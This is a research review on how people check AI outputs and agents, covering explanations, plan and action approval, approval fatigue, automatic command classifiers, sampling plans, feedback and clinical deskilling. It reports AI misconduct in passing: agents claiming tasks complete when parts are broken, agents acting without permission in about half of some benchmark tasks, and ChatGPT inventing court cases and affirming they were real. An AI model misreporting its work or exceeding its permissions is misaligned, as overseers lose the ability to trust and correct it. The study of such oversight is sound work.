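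In fact-checking, a user can often compare an AI's verdict with the documents behind it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims each. One was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false, and it was wrong about half of them. Participants saw the model's verdict and certainty, and could click to open two documents alongside. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

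Some participants also saw the model's reasons for its verdict, and others saw reasons for its uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

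The explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts. They led people to open fewer documents, probably because people thought they didn't need to read the original once they had a summary. This saves time when the summary is accurate, but fewer people will notice when it isn't.

People in all three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, which suggests the documents helped them. But the experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. People also got the same fee whatever they chose, so they lost no money by asking for more research. A fact-checker with a deadline would probably ask for it less often.

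The experiment is more informative about whether people look at evidence. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, which linked to evidence on another website, only 10% to 28% of people opened it. In this experiment, all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. A designer can copy the arrangement by displaying the relevant passage next to the answer.

People may not check evidence well even when they can easily access it. People who trusted the AI more said they used the evidence less. The researchers had removed the names of the sources to avoid bias, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A real system should name its sources to help users judge whether they are reliable.

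### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which shows the evidence for and against each answer a person is considering, instead of recommending one, and leaves the decision to the person. Fok and Weld give a reason to expect this to help when people compare options. For example, someone checking which of three exits is nearest needs to see the shortest path to each, because the path to one exit proves little without the others to compare it with.

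Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. Participants had to decide whether a house's price was low, medium or high from six facts, such as its age and location. The AI scored each fact by its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (how common the fact is among houses in this price band ÷ how common it is among all other houses)

A positive score supports the price band and a negative score counts against it. Suppose the three bands contain equal numbers of houses, and that 60% of low-priced houses, 30% of medium-priced ones and 10% of high-priced ones are over a century old. Learning that a house is that old then gives these scores, using natural logarithms:

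| Price band | Share of houses in the band over a century old | Share of other houses over a century old | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% | +1.10 |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | −0.15 |
| High | 10% | 45% | −1.50 |

In the main experiment, 302 people each judged 12 houses, and the AI's prediction was wrong for six of the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The evaluative AI group saw the evidence for all three price bands but no prediction.

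| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction only | Evidence for every price band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Hiding the prediction seems to account for the whole drop in over-reliance, because over-reliance fell just as far in the group that saw evidence for only one band. Hiding it also led people to disagree with the AI when it was right, but evidence for every band made this less common. People who saw only one set of evidence often ignored it because they couldn't tell which price it supported, and they disagreed with the AI on 41% of the houses it got right. People who saw all the evidence disagreed on 24% of those houses and took no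 longer to decide.

"Over-reliance" has an unusual meaning here, because two of the groups never saw the AI's prediction. The figures show how often people reached the same conclusion as the AI. Some would have done so without any help, but the experiment had no unaided group for comparison.

Whether evaluative AI helps also depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with showing the prediction, it reduced agreement with the AI by about 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong and about 7 when it was right. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had found the right price, evaluative AI would lead to more right answers than showing the prediction only if the AI were right less than about three-quarters of the time. The AI in the experiment was right half the time.

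The evidence can also be misleading. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one, but the actual price was high. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium. They had weighed the evidence sensibly, but nothing on the screen could have shown them that it was misleading.

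### Could the user find the error?

A designer can judge an explanation by asking whether a user could find the AI's error from it in the time available. The table applies this question to four invented outputs, and its last column illustrates that even good evidence reveals only some errors.

| AI's output | A reason that is hard to check | Something the user can check | An error that could still get through |
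|---|---|---|---|
| "The contract ends on 30 June" | "The terms indicate an end date in June" | The clause, highlighted in the contract | A later amendment in another file |
| "Pay this invoice" | "The amounts are consistent with the order" | Each charge beside the matching line of the order | The goods never arrived |
| "The ankle is broken" | "The appearance is typical of a fracture" | An X-ray of the other ankle, taken from the same angle | A harmless difference between the two ankles |
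| "This quotation is genuine" | "The wording matches the speaker's known views" | The original recording, starting a minute before the quotation | The recording is a fake |

Whether users can check evidence depends on how much time they have. A user with a minute can easily check a highlighted clause, but not a link to a 90-page contract. If users have ten seconds per case, the designer has to find evidence they can check in that time or give them longer.

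The designer can then test the explanation on real mistakes the AI has made. Suppose staff review 20 wrong outputs and 20 right ones, without knowing which are which. Without the explanation, they reject 8 of the wrong outputs and 3 of the right ones. If, with the explanation, they reject 14 wrong outputs and still only 3 right ones, it is helping them find errors. If they reject 14 wrong outputs and 9 right ones, it has mainly made them more suspicious. If they reject only 5 wrong outputs and 1 right one, it is making them more likely to agree with the AI, and the designer should replace it with evidence or remove it.

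## Checking the work of AI agents and long AI outputs

When an AI reports a contract's end date, the user can check it against one highlighted clause. Checking is harder when the AI writes a 30-page report, or acts as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The user has no single answer to compare with their own. A mistake can be among hundreds of correct sentences or lines of code, and checking them all can take as long as doing the work.

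One review may now cover several days of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. Public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The exact figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed estimates from the same organisation and found that errors in the human working times could make them too high or too low by more than a factor of two. Even 12 hours of work is a lot to check in one sitting, and at the length where a model succeeds half the time, the reviewer should expect half the results to be wrong.

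A person can step in at four points. The table shows what might happen at each if a company asked an agent to remove duplicate records from its customer list.

| Where the person steps in | A mistake the person could catch | A mistake that could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The agent intends to match customers by name alone, though some share a name | A fault in the program the agent writes to carry out a good plan |
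| Approving single actions | The agent asks to delete 4,000 records without a backup | A wrong merge made up of steps that each look harmless |
| Answering questions | The agent asks which of two addresses to keep, and would have guessed wrong | A wrong assumption that the agent never asks about |
| Reviewing the result | A customer still appears twice | A customer has vanished, and nothing on the screen shows the gap |

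### Approving the plan

A plan takes a few minutes to read, and mistakes in it can be caught before they do any harm. Plans can also reveal the problems that most often make people interrupt an agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Of them, 65% said they stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they asked. Only 34% cited a risky command the agent was about to run.

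Users seem to read plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, since a user may reject a sound plan to change a detail.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether questions about a plan help people find its mistakes. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or improving the minutes of a meeting. Three of the plans contained a seeded error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. One group just clicked a button to continue. The others had to answer one or both of these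 prompts:

- **Assumptions:** choose a step and identify what the AI took for granted in it.
- **What-if:** pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.

People who got the assumptions prompt accepted faulty work least often, and people who got the what-if prompt accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people who got no prompt. Using both prompts brought no clear benefit. The experiment gives designers a reason to prefer the assumptions prompt to the what-if prompt, but only weak grounds for adding either.

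However, in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people gave less accurate feedback with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. But in the same analysis people also did better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, whereas in the unadjusted results they did worse. One possible explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted wrong answers as right and vice versa, in which case it would favour the assumptions prompt.

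Designers can also learn little from the experiment about approving a plan before work starts, because people saw the finished draft before they answered the prompts. In separate interviews with 12 people, five focused on the draft first and only four started with the plan. The prompts often led people to return to the source documents, which may be the most useful effect of such prompts.

### Approving single actions

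Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, change a file or use a connected service, so a person can stop a harmful step before it happens. But frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges this problem in the company's own product.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval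 fatigue.

An automatic check that classifies each command as safe or risky blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Adding human approval would have raised the total only to 943, because people stopped just six commands that the check allowed.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic check the default in its product. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also does not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment, which matters because people will switch off a check that blocks too much. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

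The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggests that the problem extends beyond paid testers. In it, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to report this habit than the rest (61% against 67%). Those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to report it than those who didn't (70% against 43%). These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be sensible.

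Agents' requests for approval often leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but the user can't see what is in it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests in current products show only a command on a single line, while previews of the changes usually come with file edits.

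A designer can respond by making the software ask for approval less often and show more each time, including which files or accounts an action will change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests also showing whether the user can undo the action. The study warns that people may approve the same request repeatedly out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. Software that asks less often after repeated approvals could therefore remove a safeguard when its users are most tired.

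### Answering the agent's questions

An agent that lacks a fact can guess or ask. Asking interrupts the user, but a wrong guess in the first hour may spoil the next 20 hours of work. In the developer survey, 57% of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests when AI agents benefit from a person's involvement. Its 397 tasks cover customer service, coding, research and bargaining. A language model played the person, who could answer questions, comment on work in progress, and approve or refuse actions. Across five models, the agents' success rate was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when they worked with this simulated person as an equal partner than when they worked alone.

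Results varied widely around the average. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 13% to 67% on research tasks and from 39% to 52% on coding, but fell from 16% to 10% on airline bookings. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, did not improve, so a person's answers help only if the agent can use them.

More involvement sometimes did harm. When the simulated person also volunteered information at a fixed point, GPT-4.1 solved 27 coding and research tasks that it had failed as an equal partner, but failed 13 that it had solved in that role. Eight of the gains and seven of the losses were on research tasks. The researchers attribute the losses to help that came too early, repeated what the agent already knew or distracted it.

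They also gave GPT-4.1 one form of help at a time. The table shows the share of tasks it solved with each form of help, among those it had failed alone.

| What made the task difficult | Answers to questions | Comments on the work | Approval of actions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person had facts that the agent lacked | **48%** | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| The task had an unstated requirement | **29%** | 17% | 21% | 21% |
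| Several people wanted different things | 18% | **35%** | 15% | 24% |
| The work needed repeated checking | 14% | **31%** | 17% | 24% |
| The goal changed partway through | 22% | 33% | 11% | **44%** |

Questions worked best when the agent needed information before committing itself, and comments when the person needed something to react to. A designer could have the agent ask about requirements at the start and show an early draft when several people must agree. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 18 tasks in which the goal changes.

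In tasks with actions that required permission, agents never acted without it when the person could approve or refuse actions. When the person could only answer questions or only comment, agents acted without permission in about half of the tasks. This measure doesn't assess whether the person was right to give permission, so someone who approved everything without reading would also get a perfect score.

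The benchmark probably overstates what a real person would add. Its tasks were designed to need things that only the person could supply, and its simulated person answers immediately and never gets tired. The agents also used older models, and agents using newer ones may ask at better times.

### Reviewing the result

Review at the end can catch any mistake that leaves a trace in the finished work, but only if the reviewer finds it. Of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 55% had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

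The agent's own summary is a poor guide to what reviewers should check, since 41% of the developers often saw agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. The finished work may also contain no trace of a harmful action, such as deleting a file or sending data to another company. Reviewers need a log to find these actions, but only 20% of the developers recorded or audited what their agents did.

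Looking things up can make a reviewer more confident in a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people read long answers from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and could then research them online. Their confidence in the answers rose after the research, even when the answers were wrong. In another experiment by the same researchers, showing people arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not overall. Asking reviewers to look for evidence against a claim may therefore help, but it may also make them doubt correct claims more often.

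People who write with an AI can add its mistakes to their own correct answers. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* by Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), 34 people used a reference document and an AI's suggestions to answer questions that employees might ask a human resources department. They often kept their own correct answer and added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. An employee who received such an answer would have to work out which part to believe. Reviewers of written work should therefore look for contradictions as well as false statements.

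### Failures that nobody reports

User complaints may miss many of an AI's failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. An AI model labelled 63% of them as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign of a problem. Sometimes the AI stated something false with complete confidence and the user accepted it. In other cases, the AI answered a different question from the one the user meant, or the user left.

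The 79% does not measure how many failures users overlooked, because some users may have noticed the mistake and left. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never responded to the AI's answer. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without a visible sign fell to 50%.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. This was almost bound to happen, because the original users never saw the new answers and couldn't object to them. But even in the longer conversations, users didn't complain about half the failures, which is a good reason not to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that an AI is working well.

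### Court cases that did not exist

Some of the best-known examples of unchecked AI output come from lawyers. Ashktorab and colleagues mention a judge who sanctioned a lawyer for relying on a court case that ChatGPT had invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit over an injury on a flight, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a document citing several decisions that did not exist. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. In 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts in several countries have since dealt with similar filings.

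This mistake was unusually easy to catch. Anyone with access to a legal database could have searched for each case in about a minute, and a program could search for all of them before a lawyer reads the draft. But that search would not show whether the AI had misdescribed a real case, so someone still has to read the passage that the draft relies on.

### A worked review plan

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle 1,000 complaints a week, and the agent takes about eight actions on each. If staff spent ten seconds approving each of the 8,000 actions, they would need about 22 hours a week, and much of that time would be wasted because of approval fatigue. The shop can instead choose a check for each type of action based on how much harm a mistake would do and whether staff could undo it.

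| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Harm if wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Nothing to undo | Low, if the agent can open only that order | The software limits access and keeps a log |
| Mark a complaint as resolved | Yes | Low | Staff review a random sample |
| Send a routine reply | No, but staff can send a correction | Low | The software compares names, dates and amounts with the order; staff review a sample |
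| Refund up to $50 | With difficulty | Low | The software confirms the payment and looks for an earlier refund; staff review a sample |
| Refund more than $50 | With difficulty | Moderate | A person approves it with the order and payment on the screen |
| Delete a customer's account | No | High | A person approves it, and the shop keeps a copy for 30 days |
| Email every customer | No | High | A person approves the text and the list of recipients |

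The automatic checks should use the shop's original records, because a check based on the agent's summary would repeat any mistake in it. They should also stop the action when the records don't match, instead of showing a warning that staff may learn to ignore.

If about 50 actions a week need approval and each takes three minutes to review, staff will spend two and a half hours a week on them. At ten requests a day, each one is much more likely to get careful attention. For complicated complaints, the agent can also submit a short plan first, so that a person can correct a misunderstanding before it affects several actions.

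The shop then has to decide how many completed complaints to sample. This formula gives the chance that reviewers find at least one faulty case:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of cases with a fault × share of faults that reviewers notice)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of cases sampled

If 5% of cases have a fault and reviewers notice every fault, a sample of 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they notice only half, the chance drops to 78%, and the shop needs to sample about 120 cases to get back to 95%. At five minutes each, those 120 reviews take ten hours. With the approvals, the plan takes 12.5 hours a week instead of 22.

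Staff should choose these cases at random, because a sample of complaints about the agent would leave out the failures that nobody reports. They can add cases of types that have gone wrong before, but should count them separately. If reviewers find three faults in the 120 random cases and usually notice half of all faults, the true rate is probably around 5%, or 50 faulty cases a week. The shop can then require approval for the type of action that caused the faults until somebody fixes the problem, and review similar cases outside the sample.

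One person or team should set these rules for everyone. In the developer survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while the type of work explained only 2%. If each employee at the shop chose their own settings, the amount of checking would probably depend more on who was on duty than on how risky the task was.

Sampling finds mistakes only after the agent has made them, so it suits actions that staff can correct afterwards. The shop can use sampling for more of the agent's actions by delaying their effects. For example, if the software holds each reply for an hour before sending it, staff can still stop a batch of wrong replies when a reviewer finds the first one.

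## Training users, giving feedback and keeping skills

Users who know how a program tends to fail can make better use of the evidence on the screen. Organisations try to teach this through training, a term that covers three measures with different effects. The table shows what each might involve for doctors who use a program that looks for fractures on children's X-rays.

| Measure | What the doctor might learn | What it could change | What it can't do |
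|---|---|---|---|
| General teaching about AI | Image programs make mistakes, sometimes with high confidence | How often the doctor follows any AI | Show which of this program's boxes to doubt |
| Training on this system | The program often marks healthy growth plates, as in these 20 examples | Which boxes the doctor checks closely | Prepare the doctor for errors that nobody has found yet |
| Outcome feedback | "You accepted this box, and there was no fracture" | What the doctor believes about the program's accuracy and their own | Teach much if errors are rare or the answer comes late |

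### General lessons and lessons about one system

People can learn about AI without getting better at judging its advice. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played a language model being trained. They rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group of 133 did (55.2 against 51.4). But trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because the control group's material also covered AI's limitations. A simple warning may lower trust as much as a more elaborate lesson, and lower trust does not show that people can tell good advice from bad.

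Studies disagree on whether training improves how people use AI. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025) found no benefit, while *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. The physicians in Pakistan who did worse when ChatGPT was wrong had all completed 20 hours of AI training. General teaching has the same weakness as an overall accuracy figure, because both give users the same reason to doubt the AI in every case.

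Training on one system can be more precise. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes giving users plain summaries of how a model is likely to behave, since few people know what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for their own task. The designer can build the training from mistakes found while testing the AI. Users should also see correct answers of the same type, or they may learn to reject every box near a growth plate.

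There is little evidence for this approach. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (2025) reports a benefit, but controlling a changing process has little in common with reading X-rays. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, suggest that practice with a specific tool may matter more than theory. In their vote, 99% of the participating specialists supported practical training with approved systems. This recommendation is based on expert opinion, because the group found no prospective studies it could grade. This kind of training also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model, so someone has to check whether the model still makes the same mistakes.

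### Telling people whether they were right

Most experiments on AI advice give people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 studies in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only ten studies gave any participants the right answer after each case.

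The table gives the average synergy in standardised units, with 95% credible intervals. A positive figure means that people working with AI did better than both people alone and AI alone.

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

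In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, a doctor who reads the explanation "a dark line crosses the bone" 20 times needs to learn whether each bone was broken to find out that this persuasive explanation is weak evidence of a fracture.

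This is an association, because none of the studies compared people who received feedback with people who didn't. Researchers can give instant feedback only when a task has a known answer, and people may find such tasks easier to check for reasons other than the feedback. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, for example, people who received feedback beat the AI whether or not they saw explanations, perhaps because people and the AI were about equally good at the task.

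Berger and colleagues checked whether other known differences between the studies could account for the pattern, and its direction held in all 12 analyses. But the positive figure for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 of 370 results, and its interval includes zero. The evidence is stronger that explanations without feedback were associated with worse results than the better partner would have achieved alone.

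### Showing radiologists their past results

Feedback can also come as a summary of many cases. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans in two rounds. For each of 75 cases in the first round, they made a diagnosis alone, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. At least 30 days later, each radiologist saw a page comparing their accuracy alone, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with the AI. The page also listed how many of the changes they made after seeing the AI's answers had been right and how many had been wrong. They had to answer a question about the page before starting the second round, which had 100 more cases and showed the AI's answer from the start.

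Fifty cases appeared in both rounds:

| Who decided | Correct on the 50 shared cases |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone, first round | 62.5% |
| Radiologists with the AI, first round | 65.7% |
| Radiologists with the AI, second round, after the summary | 64.7% |
| AI alone | 70.0% |

The summary brought no significant improvement. Under-reliance was the main problem in both rounds. In the first, radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 20% of disagreements. In the second, the AI was right in 65% of the cases where they overruled it.

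The experiment can't isolate the summary's effect because Chen and colleagues changed the order of advice at the same time, and one change could have helped while the other harmed. The radiologists also had less reason to defer to the AI than the averages suggest. In the first round, the AI got about 52 of 75 cases right and a typical radiologist 47, and they disagreed on about 23. A lead of five cases on so few disagreements could easily be luck, so a radiologist could reasonably doubt that the AI was better.

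The summary also could not show which advice to reject, because it gave only overall accuracy. Dividing the results by the size or position of the suspected tumour might have helped, but with 75 cases per person, most of the groups would have been too small to learn from.

### Why feedback fails at work

In an experiment, the right answer can appear a second after the decision, but at work it may take months, and by then the user has forgotten why they agreed with the AI. A child with a missed fracture may go to a different hospital, so the first doctor never hears of it. The user's decision can also determine whether anyone learns the right answer. A man whose scan looks clear may not have a biopsy, so a false alarm is more likely to come to light than a missed cancer. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues showed that even immediate outcomes can hide the fact that a classification is useless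 if doctors treat nearly everyone it favours.

Feedback may not reveal rare errors. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a user who gets perfect feedback on 30 cases has a 55% chance of seeing no mistakes. The user may then conclude that the system does not err. Even 100 right answers in a row are consistent with an error rate of nearly 3%.

Mori and colleagues warn of algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system fail begin to disregard it even when it is right. A user who has seen only a few outcomes may therefore go from relying on the system too much to relying on it too little after the first visible mistake.

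An organisation can reduce these problems by pooling feedback. Suppose each user handles 100 cases a month, the AI gets two wrong, and users learn the right answer in one case in ten. Each user will then learn of an AI error about once every five months, but a team of 50 will together learn of ten a month. The organisation can use those ten errors to train everyone on the system, showing them alongside some of the AI's right answers and its overall error rate. The collection will still lack errors that nobody discovers, so the organisation also needs to follow up a random sample of cases.

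### Detection without AI after routine AI use

Using an AI may also change how well people work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced a program that marks possible growths, which was then on for some days and off for others.

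The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

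The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall:

- **Patients:** Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record.
- **Time:** The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that this could strongly affect how many adenomas they found.
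- **Chance:** Centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good first period could produce this pattern.

Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which was higher than their unaided rate at the time but lower than their unaided rate before they started using AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that trials may overstate AI's benefit if exposure to it has already lowered the unaided rate used for comparison. But a change in patients could also have lowered the later rates, both with and without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not fall, though these were too rare for a precise comparison.

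Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
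| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. The estimate for experienced doctors was uncertain enough that their rate could still have fallen by roughly five points. Inexperienced doctors had also gained well over a year of practice by the last period, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

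Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, so any loss may be temporary. Three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of practice to lose an ability, and a lapse in attention is more plausible. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline at a Japanese centre where half the rooms had AI from 2021 to 2023, though growing experience could have masked a loss there too.

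Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) warns that when a program flags an urgent finding, the trainee loses the chance to search the scan unprompted. Mori and colleagues want doctors to have basic competence before they use AI, but they found too little evidence to recommend when in training to introduce it.

### Keeping reviewers able to catch errors

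Catching an AI's omissions takes the same skill as working without the AI, because the reviewer has to find things it did not mark. Suppose an AI marks 900 of 1,000 polyps. A doctor who finds 60 of the other 100 brings the total to 960. If the doctor's skill declines and they find only 40, the total is 940. Detection falls by only two percentage points, but missed polyps rise by half, from 40 to 60.

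Good results with AI can hide a loss of skill. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a study of US veterans' hospitals in which adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI devices were available and fell slightly elsewhere. An accompanying editorial warned that trainees could come to depend on the devices, which would hide their weaknesses until they had to work without them. Mori and colleagues recommend monitoring performance before, during and after an AI's introduction. That monitoring can detect a loss of skill only if it includes work done without the AI.

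Regularly working without AI is the most obvious way to counter skill loss, and The Decoder reports that experts called for it after the Polish study. But the Polish doctors were already doing almost half their procedures without AI, and detection fell in those procedures. If the AI caused the fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, and showed no decline. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work, so they don't show how much is enough.

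If the organisation uses unaided cases to measure skill, it should choose them at random, because staff may otherwise use the AI for the hard ones. A department would need about 800 procedures in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, so monitoring a group would be easier than monitoring a single doctor. Where withholding AI could harm patients, staff can instead read old scans with known answers without AI.

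Rotation would give staff longer periods without AI, for example one week in five as the second reader who never sees its output. This might restore habits of attention that an occasional unaided case does not. None of the colonoscopy studies tested rotation. The Norwegian doctors' results after they stopped using AI could mean that their skills recovered or that they never lost any.

When an AI rarely makes mistakes, periodically seeding errors gives reviewers more practice at catching them. If an AI is wrong once in 200 cases, adding three seeded errors gives the reviewer four chances to practise instead of one. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice. Anthropic's one-off test with planted commands showed that seeding can reveal poor vigilance, but not whether regular seeding would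 improve it. The software must remove each seeded error before anyone acts on it, and the organisation should count how often reviewers reject correct answers, in case seeding has made them more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors.

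## Testing a protocol before release

An organisation can also use seeded errors to test whether a protocol works before depending on it. The test has to include the people who will use the AI, because a model that does well by itself may do badly when they use it.

### What a test of the model alone misses

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each, participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to their choice. Three groups each had to consult a different language model. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

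When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right level of care about as often as the control group did, but were worse at naming conditions. The table shows the points at which relevant conditions dropped out.

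| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

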